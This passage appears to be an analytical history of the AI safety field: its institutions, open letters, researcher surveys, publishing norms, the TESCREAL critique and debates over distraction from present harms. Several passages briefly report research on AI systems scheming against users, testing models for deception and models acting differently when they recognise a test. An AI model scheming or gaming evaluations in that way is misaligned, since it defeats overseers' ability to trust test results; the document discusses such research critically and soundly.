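Bostrom had made the subject more respectable by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where people could write about superintelligence as employees of a famous university. The Singularity Institute made a smaller change in January 2013, when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had agreed to take a new name when it sold the Summit to Singularity University, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. The new name also dropped a word that most scientists by then associated with Kurzweil. There is little sign that the change alone won anyone over, and the institute continued to publish much of its work as its own technical reports.

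*Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, did more. Yudkowsky had been making its main arguments for a decade. In terms of the arithmetic above, the claim had hardly changed, but a professor was now making it, with the references and qualifications that academics expect.

Russell had more influence than Bostrom among computer scientists. He and Peter Norvig had written the textbook from which most of them had learned AI, and its 2010 edition already discussed both Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Russell also traced the worry to a different source. He liked to quote Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that in 1960 Wiener warned of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate people. Wiener made his case in the journal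 *Science*, so the idea had excellent scientific standing then, but it lost some of it through its later association with singularity enthusiasts.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) calls a landmark. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the sceptical Yann LeCun, and both chairs of the AAAI panel, which the letter cited as a precedent. The letter was broad enough for both LeCun and MIRI's staff to sign and committed nobody to very much, but it let researchers work on safety without appearing to join the singularity movement. Musk's gift that month funded such work, and the following year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*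 described it in terms that any machine learning researcher could use.

Belfield, who works at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, lists nine research groups and other bodies set up between December 2014 and November 2017 to study AI's effects on society. They include Russell's centre at Berkeley, but several others, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, work in AI ethics and did not grow out of Good's or Yudkowsky's ideas. The Puerto Rico meeting therefore can't explain all of the interest in AI's effects during this period.

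In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another meeting, this time at Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met eight years before. Several thousand AI researchers signed the resulting principles. One principle calls for strict controls on systems designed to improve themselves recursively, a prospect the panel had mostly doubted.

The letters became bolder in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement and LeCun did not. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed, which helped the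 statement's prominence more than its credibility, because each of them was building the technology.

Governments then took up the subject. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, about thirty countries nominated experts to advise on an *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report discusses loss of control over AI alongside fraud, biological weapons and unemployment, and notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Getting a chapter in such a report, with the disagreement stated, considerably raised the standing of a subject that academics had regarded as fringe.

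The old associations could still damage reputations. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, and in April 2024 Oxford closed his institute after years of friction with the philosophy faculty.

### Did endorsements change minds, or did the machines?

When Hinton signed the mild letter of 2015, he thought that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had changed his mind because of what language models could now do. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, says in Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that many sceptics on the community's fringes also suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT appeared.

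However, Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median AI researcher gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5% chance in surveys from both 2016 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers moved their forecasts for human-level machines earlier, but this estimate did not change. It may have been similar even before the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and the 29 who replied gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%.

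If those answers are roughly right, the typical researcher already took the danger somewhat seriously while the field was still fringe, and the change since then has been in how freely people talk about it. This fits Karnofsky's impression, from his first years in San Francisco, that AI researchers feared looking unserious but had no strong objections. The steady median may also hide changes in opinion, because a person can write "5%" to mean "small", and because the median does not change if a few eminent people move from 5% to 30%, as some did in 2023.

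The timing helps to separate the two causes. In 2015 the best AI systems could caption photographs and play old video games but could not hold a sensible conversation, so the research centres and grants of that period probably owed more to Bostrom, Russell and the letter than to what AI could do. After 2022 advances in AI mattered more. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The 2023 statement probably depended on both causes, because Hinton would not have signed it without ChatGPT, and no organisation would have been ready to ask him without the earlier campaign.

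The AAAI returned to the subject in 2025 with a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025), which has one chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a discussion of AGI in which Horvitz again took part, this time with Russell. However, of 475 people who answered a survey for the report, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

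### Ahmed and colleagues on how the field makes knowledge

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton looked at the same rise with more suspicion in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study grew out of her time as a student at Berkeley, where she kept meeting members of a tight-knit community who believed in these ideas but had little influence on other academics. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to increase that influence. The team looked at who had received grants from his Future Fund as a starting point for identifying people who did AI safety work, then examined where those people met, what they read and how they published. Their qualitative study describes a culture but does not test whether that culture's claims are true.

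The team concentrated on four activities, one of which was online community-building through forums and career advice. The website 80,000 Hours, for example, told readers that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Newcomers read mostly the same books, including *Superintelligence* and two by Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

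The second activity was forecasting, which turns an opinion about an unprecedented event into a number that an official or a reporter can quote. The third was writing research papers. Many were posted on web forums without peer review, and other members began to build on them within days. The fourth was running prize competitions. The funder chooses the question and judges the answers, so people outside the community who want the money have to argue on its terms. The Future Fund's prizes for arguments about AI risk worked this way.

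According to the summary on the website of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the team concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community" whose practices reinforce one another. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will keep reaching public debate. The team argues that people need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims.

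The description is broadly convincing, because a student can find books, friends, training, a grant and a job inside one network. But Belfield had applied the term "epistemic community" to AI researchers four years earlier in a friendlier sense. Political scientists also use it for nuclear physicists and climate scientists, and Belfield notes that such groups persuade governments best when they are credible, cohesive and sure of their case. The cohesion that makes Ahmed's team wary is also how experts usually get heard. Because AI safety researchers share a culture, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent researchers, but the shared culture doesn't show whether they are right.

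Starting from a single fund's grants may also have made the community look more united than it is. Ahmed mentions computer science professors who took the money as they would any other grant. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and met more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that they had collected papers on power in AI that had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. The contributors then reviewed one another's work in what Metcalf calls a supportive process. Alignment researchers had responded similarly to unsympathetic reviewers, by setting up a place to publish among people who shared their concerns.

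### Speed, openness and peer review

Transformer's article also argues against insularity, and Transformer has close ties to the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of AI safety. Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. In London and around San Francisco, its grantees, researchers at AI companies and the people who evaluate those companies often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

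Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. A worse problem is that people who share an expectation may see it confirmed too easily. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers who hoped for conversation recorded the impressive signs and overlooked the rest. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield's team take scheming seriously, but they worry that a small, overlapping group of authors who expect superintelligence soon may read too much into a striking transcript.

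AI safety researchers have a reasonable defence for publishing without peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many use ChatGPT to write their reviews that a major conference has condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers generally now post papers online before review. Discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are free to read, quick and often more detailed than a referee's report.

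This defence works well for results that a stranger can check, such as a proof or an experiment on a public model with published code, but badly for company research on models that outsiders can't examine. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. The forums are also less open to writers than to readers. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and professional work on alignment is not enough to do that.

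*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the field needs stricter checks than the rest of AI because its researchers have to show that something will never happen. The statistics of testing support this argument, since a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Even those attempts prove little if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

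In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. He coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He also had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. The pilot justifies little beyond doing the larger study he has planned.

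In an early response from the field, *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal that would pay its reviewers, print a reviewer-written guide to each accepted paper and aim to publish within about a month. MacKinlay and Riedel want it to bridge LessWrong and the wider scientific world, though one reader told them the announcement sounded written for LessWrong. They planned to begin with theory and not to accept replications of experiments, so the journal would do little at first about the lack of independent checks.

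### What AI researchers now think

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked thousands of researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named an existential risk, though another large survey appears to conflict with this result.

| | AI Impacts | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
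| Responses used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question | How likely is it that AI causes extinction or something similar? | What one thing worries you most? |
| Answer | 5% (median) | Existential risk, 3%; alignment and control, 4%; malicious use, 11% |

Both results can be true, because one question asks for a probability and the other for a ranking. A researcher may be certain that AI already spreads misinformation, think it has a 5% chance of ending the human race, and still name misinformation as the greater concern. But a 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million deaths on average. Someone who meant the number literally would likely mention extinction, so many respondents probably hold their 5% loosely.

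O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a normal technology and that "AI safety" has the wrong priorities. Their figure for existential risk is low partly because they sorted the answers into 51 categories, none of which scored above 11%. Existential risk and alignment combined would roughly match jobs, at 7%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they used came from only about 4% of the people they invited. The rate for AI Impacts, which paid its respondents and didn't mention risk in its invitation, was 15%.

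AI Impacts has critics too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who sat on the 2009 panel, argues that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A related charge is that worried researchers inflated the result, but Grace points out that respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This answers the charge fairly well, but it also means that many of the experts surveyed had hardly considered the question.

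Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos supporting those views, and then polled them. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was between 40% and 60% before the event started, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026).

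None of these surveys directly measured whether experts consider AI safety good science, and the two large ones predate the AI agents and mathematical discoveries of 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer with a survey of 111 AI experts. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the field's name for Omohundro's argument that agents with different goals will share aims such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about AI safety also worried least. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Most of these experts had accepted the concern without knowing one of its main arguments, so they had probably relied on the people who endorsed it or on what they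 had seen AI systems do.

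## The charge that AI safety is an ideology that distracts from present harms

Critics of AI safety, many of them from AI ethics, often make three claims together: that it descends from transhumanism and eugenics, that it works like a religion, and that it draws attention and money away from harms AI is already doing. Each claim could be true without the others. Anyone who takes the danger of AI on trust has reason to ask where the people they trust got their ideas, and archives can settle much of that question. AI safety may resemble a religion, but the resemblance may prove little. Only measurement can show whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

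### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, she and her colleagues there study the poorly paid workers the technology industry depends on, many of them in the Global South, and the beliefs of the people who want to build AGI.

In April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published the paper in which Gebru and Émile Torres argue that those beliefs come from eugenics. Torres had been a longtermist before deciding that the view was dangerous. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, the least familiar, adds the hope of settling space and re-engineering the universe. Its best-known modern advocate is Ben Goertzel. Torres explains in Truthdig's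 *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, that the acronym began as shorthand. Torres and Gebru could hardly mention Bostrom without adding that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

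1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. The first wave of eugenicists wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hopes to improve people within a single generation, through genetic engineering and other technology.
2. The other outlooks in the bundle grew out of transhumanism or overlap with it, and the same people move between them.
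3. The eugenicists' prejudices survive in these circles, above all the habit of ranking people by intelligence.
4. Billionaires who share the outlook have paid for much of the race to build AGI, from which they expect either utopia or apocalypse.
5. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. The race therefore yields unsafe products, and talk of extinction lets companies pose as humanity's guardians while they avoid answering for the harm they do now.

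Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead.

Transhumanism has a documented link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, went on promoting eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. It is less clear how much the transhumanist movement of the 1990s owed to him. Bostrom's own history traces the movement to the Enlightenment and long before, and the Extropians, who distrusted every government, would have hated a state breeding programme. Philosophers do call the free choice of enhancements "liberal eugenics". Torres replies that liberal eugenics would end up restricting freedom in practice, which may be right but is a forecast rather than history.

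There is also evidence of prejudice. Bostrom wrote a racist message in 1996, and Torres found several leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his claims about race and IQ. But Torres describes the article that collected these cases as a catalogue of the most egregious ones, so it can't show how common such attitudes are among longtermists, or whether they are more common than among, say, economists.

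Gebru and Torres are right that believers in superintelligence founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies in the race to AGI. Their account is less convincing on why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed. Gebru says that neither man belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, and suggests that they were drawn in by people who did, such as Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever. But Torres remembers longtermists struggling for years to persuade both men. If those efforts failed and both became alarmed within months of ChatGPT's release, the simpler explanation is the one Hinton gave, that the machines had become much better than he expected.

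The point about testing doesn't depend on the history. Many AI safety researchers would accept it, since they also worry that no list of tests covers what a general system might do.

### Brennan's reply, and whether origins matter

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will largely determine how that future turns out. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech.

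Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. Globaia's summary of the TESCREAL paper notes that the paper allows for this, and that its claim is about the ideas behind the race rather than everyone associated with them. Even so, the label covers both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want it as fast as possible, so it is of little use for predicting what anyone will do about AI.

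Torres also argues that the bundle is dangerous because it combines a utopian vision with a habit of adding up value. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could live in the future. If their value is added up, even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive, as in Pascal's mugging, and a person who believed this could justify nearly anything. Reading about utopian movements that turned violent led Torres to this worry.

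Brennan answers that hardly anyone acts on such sums. Philosophers in these circles mostly treat them as paradoxes to escape, and large funders divide their money between helping present and future people. People who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous AI within decades and think the probability is substantial, so the danger to the eight billion people alive today is reason enough for them to do the work. On this account, the disagreement with Torres is more about facts than ethics. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, it deserves attention on almost any moral view, and longtermism wouldn't justify much attention without that risk.

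That is persuasive about motives today, but less so about the field's early years, when some of the Singularity Institute's supporters did argue that even tiny chances mattered because the stakes were enormous.

Brennan's essay is weaker when it criticizes Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research and once called for people to slow or halt technological innovation. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies on ventilators. That's a fair question for Torres, but the answer doesn't affect whether the seven movements share a history or a set of prejudices. Brennan also says early on that the essay will mostly discuss Torres, and it doesn't answer Gebru's points about testing and exploited workers.

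Even if every historical claim in the TESCREAL paper were true, it wouldn't follow that advanced AI is safe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and critics of AI safety use both. Whether Good's argument holds depends on whether better machines find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, not on who repeats it. Good and Norbert Wiener also raised the problem of controlling such machines decades before the Extropian movement began.

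The origins of a claim matter more when it has a value built into it. According to Torres, Bostrom first defined existential risk in terms of transhumanism, and the usual definition still includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A transhumanist might count a million contented years on Earth, with no enhancement or space travel, as an existential catastrophe. Most people wouldn't, but they would agree with the transhumanist that everyone dying is a catastrophe. So the concept's transhumanist origins could distort how the field weighs delay against danger, but people don't have to be transhumanists to object to extinction.

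### The resemblance to prophecy

Gebru calls the bundle "a secular religion" that suits billionaires, because it asks them to save humanity but never to give up their money or treat their workers better. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in a 2008 article and then in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, where the faithful would have new and incorruptible bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, biology is the corrupt part, intelligent machines bring the new world, and uploaded minds leave their ageing bodies behind. Geraci was more interested in what the forecasts did for the people who made them, such as winning prestige and money for robotics, than in whether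 the forecasts were right.

The comparison fits Kurzweil closely. It also fits the young Yudkowsky, who trusted a superintelligence to discover what was right and act on it. It fits AI safety less well. In the ancient texts God guarantees that the good side wins, whereas Yudkowsky has held since about 2002 that nobody guarantees a good outcome and that a superintelligence would by default kill everyone, including believers.

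Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, goes further than Geraci and concludes that the similarities make the warnings matter less for policy and more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This doesn't follow, because the similarities don't show a mistake in the argument behind the warnings. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a catastrophe that people bring on themselves and might escape by changing their ways, and physicists can still calculate what a hydrogen bomb does to a city. The resemblance does suggest that some people would find the story attractive even if it were false, so the number of believers is weaker evidence than it looks.

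In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the book on which Horgan drew, the astrophysicist Adam Becker describes a faith in technological salvation that turns every problem into a technical one, makes its believers richer and promises them an escape from all limits, including death. He also attacks the forecasts themselves, arguing that exponential trends always end and that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. If he is right, these objections could refute the prediction of an intelligence explosion, which a comparison with religion cannot do. The evidence so far is mixed. Exponential growth does always stop, but perhaps only after it has continued for a very long time. AI's abilities are as uneven as Becker's view of intelligence would suggest, yet AI systems have helped to prove famous theorems and, by METR's estimate, begun to speed up their own development.

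### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The dispute over distraction became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. The letter cited the paper over which Gebru had left Google, and one of her co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Later that year, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. A week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims of doomsday sounded "closer to a religion than research".

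A House of Lords committee also concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it could not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this and adds that even the committee's list of immediate harms fits poorer countries badly.

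Some prominent people in AI safety openly rank present harms below future dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines cleverer than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. But these rankings are only opinions, and to show that they distract from present harms, a critic has to show that they lead somebody to worry less about those harms, work less on them or spend less on them.

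In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people worry less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through the survey company Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

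| Experiment (2024) | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36, on 10-point scales |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (5-point scale); impact up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (10-point scales) |

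The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than extinction.

The drop of 0.42 in May is the one result that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger June experiment didn't repeat it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

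*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. And participants could rate two dangers equally high, whereas a legislature with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

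People who want the public to worry about extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

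### Two research fields

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Only 9.5% of these 6,442 papers matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

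They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. With two groups of similar size, chance alone would give about 50%, so the division is real. But 51% of the authors on the map had matched keywords from both fields. The calculation apparently leaves these people out or assigns each to one field, since the published percentages are exactly consistent with there being only two kinds of author. Either choice makes the fields look more separate than they are.

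Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence on these few people therefore arises because they have so many co-authors, and it would exist even if the fields had no quarrel. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller do not compare these results with other pairs of specialities, such as computer vision and translation, which may be just as far apart for reasons unrelated to ideology.

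Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety takes a wealthy white man as its model of the human being, an idea they draw from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter. As a result, they say, the field treats harm to Black people as mere "bias" and reserves "catastrophe" for harm that would affect wealthy white men. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by topic, using their titles and abstracts.

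| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Study human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro found that of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They admit that this result is partly built into their method, because the classification defined most work on social bias as ethics. Their finding about vocabulary is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the models sorted the papers. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Some of the others had found that safety measures, including filters for toxic language and even alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers published this work as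 ethics.

The same counts are evidence against the simple claim that safety research displaced ethics research. While safety papers multiplied, ethics papers nearly quadrupled and stayed at 5% to 7% of the total. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research, but the counts can't show that. Catastrophic risk didn't dominate the safety papers either. Only 28 of them dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, though Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of that work.

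None of these studies measured money or legislators' time, where distraction is most plausible because both are limited. Testing the claim about money would require knowing where donors would otherwise have given. Someone who came to AI through effective altruism might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, not audits of hiring software. Government priorities are easier to observe. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers announced that it would not focus on bias. But they cited crime and national security as their reasons, so the change is poor evidence that talk of extinction was to blame. The European Union's AI Act covers both discrimination in hiring and the risks of the most capable models, so lawmakers can deal with both, but nobody knows what they would have done without talk of extinction.

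### What the critics want, and where the two sides agree

The critics also propose remedies. In a response published three days after the pause letter, DAIR (2023) asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru called for companies to prove that they had not trained their systems on stolen data, to ask people's permission before using their data, and to pay data workers properly. She described Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. She thinks existing agencies could enforce many of these demands, because companies that claim to be building a godlike machine still have suppliers and staff like any other company.

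Silva and Oduro want to change what counts as a safety problem. Most leading developers' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not for discrimination. Nvidia is an exception, as its policy requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". Other companies could do the same and keep their existing thresholds. But Silva and Oduro don't want safety researchers simply to absorb work on race into their existing methods, because researchers who test models only against benchmarks would still learn little about the people affected.

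Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to share tests, conferences and methods. A single benchmark could test whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats social groups fairly. Interpretability researchers could help auditors find where a model's bias comes from, and ethicists who know how to consult communities could help decide whose values a model should follow. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds conferences for both fields, but Roytburg and Miller point out that its call for papers puts the two in separate tracks.

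They also cite support for the 2023 pause as common ground, which overstates the agreement. DAIR agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its framing as fearmongering and hype. The two sides agree more on means. Both want companies to disclose more about their models and let outsiders inspect them, and both doubt that the companies will police themselves. An auditor with access to a model's training data and internal tests could look for both racial bias and signs of deception. The two sides would still disagree about a model that passed the audit. Gebru would object if its makers had underpaid the people who labelled its data, and Yudkowsky would want to stop them from building a more capable one.

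## Technology investors who came to oppose AI safety

Gebru complains that believers in superintelligence have too much power over technology. Some rich investors worry instead that the believers who fear superintelligence might stop technological progress. These investors know AI safety well because they come from the same circles as its advocates. Thiel paid for much of the Singularity Institute's early work, and Andreessen shared the Extropians' hope of defeating death. In September 2025, Thiel told a private audience in San Francisco that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were helping the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian prophecy rules the world before it ends.

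The split follows a tension in More's Extropian principles, which called for developing technology carefully but also for refusing to hold it back. People could hold both views as long as nobody could build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky eventually put caution first and asked governments for a ban, while Thiel and Andreessen favored progress and kept the Extropians' distrust of central control.

### How Thiel lost patience

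Thiel drifted away before he became hostile to AI safety. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, but then took little part in the community for about ten years. His aims may have changed less than the institute's. He was already impatient for the singularity in 2009, while Yudkowsky grew steadily more pessimistic about its consequences.

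In April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment in time, but that people should still try to improve the odds slightly because it would be more dignified to die trying. Thiel ridiculed the essay in speeches and treated the rationalists as reflecting a general pessimism about technology. He did not say where Yudkowsky's technical argument went wrong. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he compared effective altruists and Bay Area rationalists to Calvinists. He said they call themselves rational but believe that the mind is "spaghetti code" and can never be right about anything.

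### Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

Thiel thinks economic growth lets people get richer without taking from one another. If growth stops, he expects politics to become a fight over shares and end in authoritarian rule. He thinks progress has stalled almost everywhere except in computing. For instance, travel got faster for centuries, then slower when airlines retired Concorde in 2003. He sees AI as the main exception, although in 2025 he guessed that its effect would be on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. He therefore expects less from AI than Yudkowsky or Altman does.

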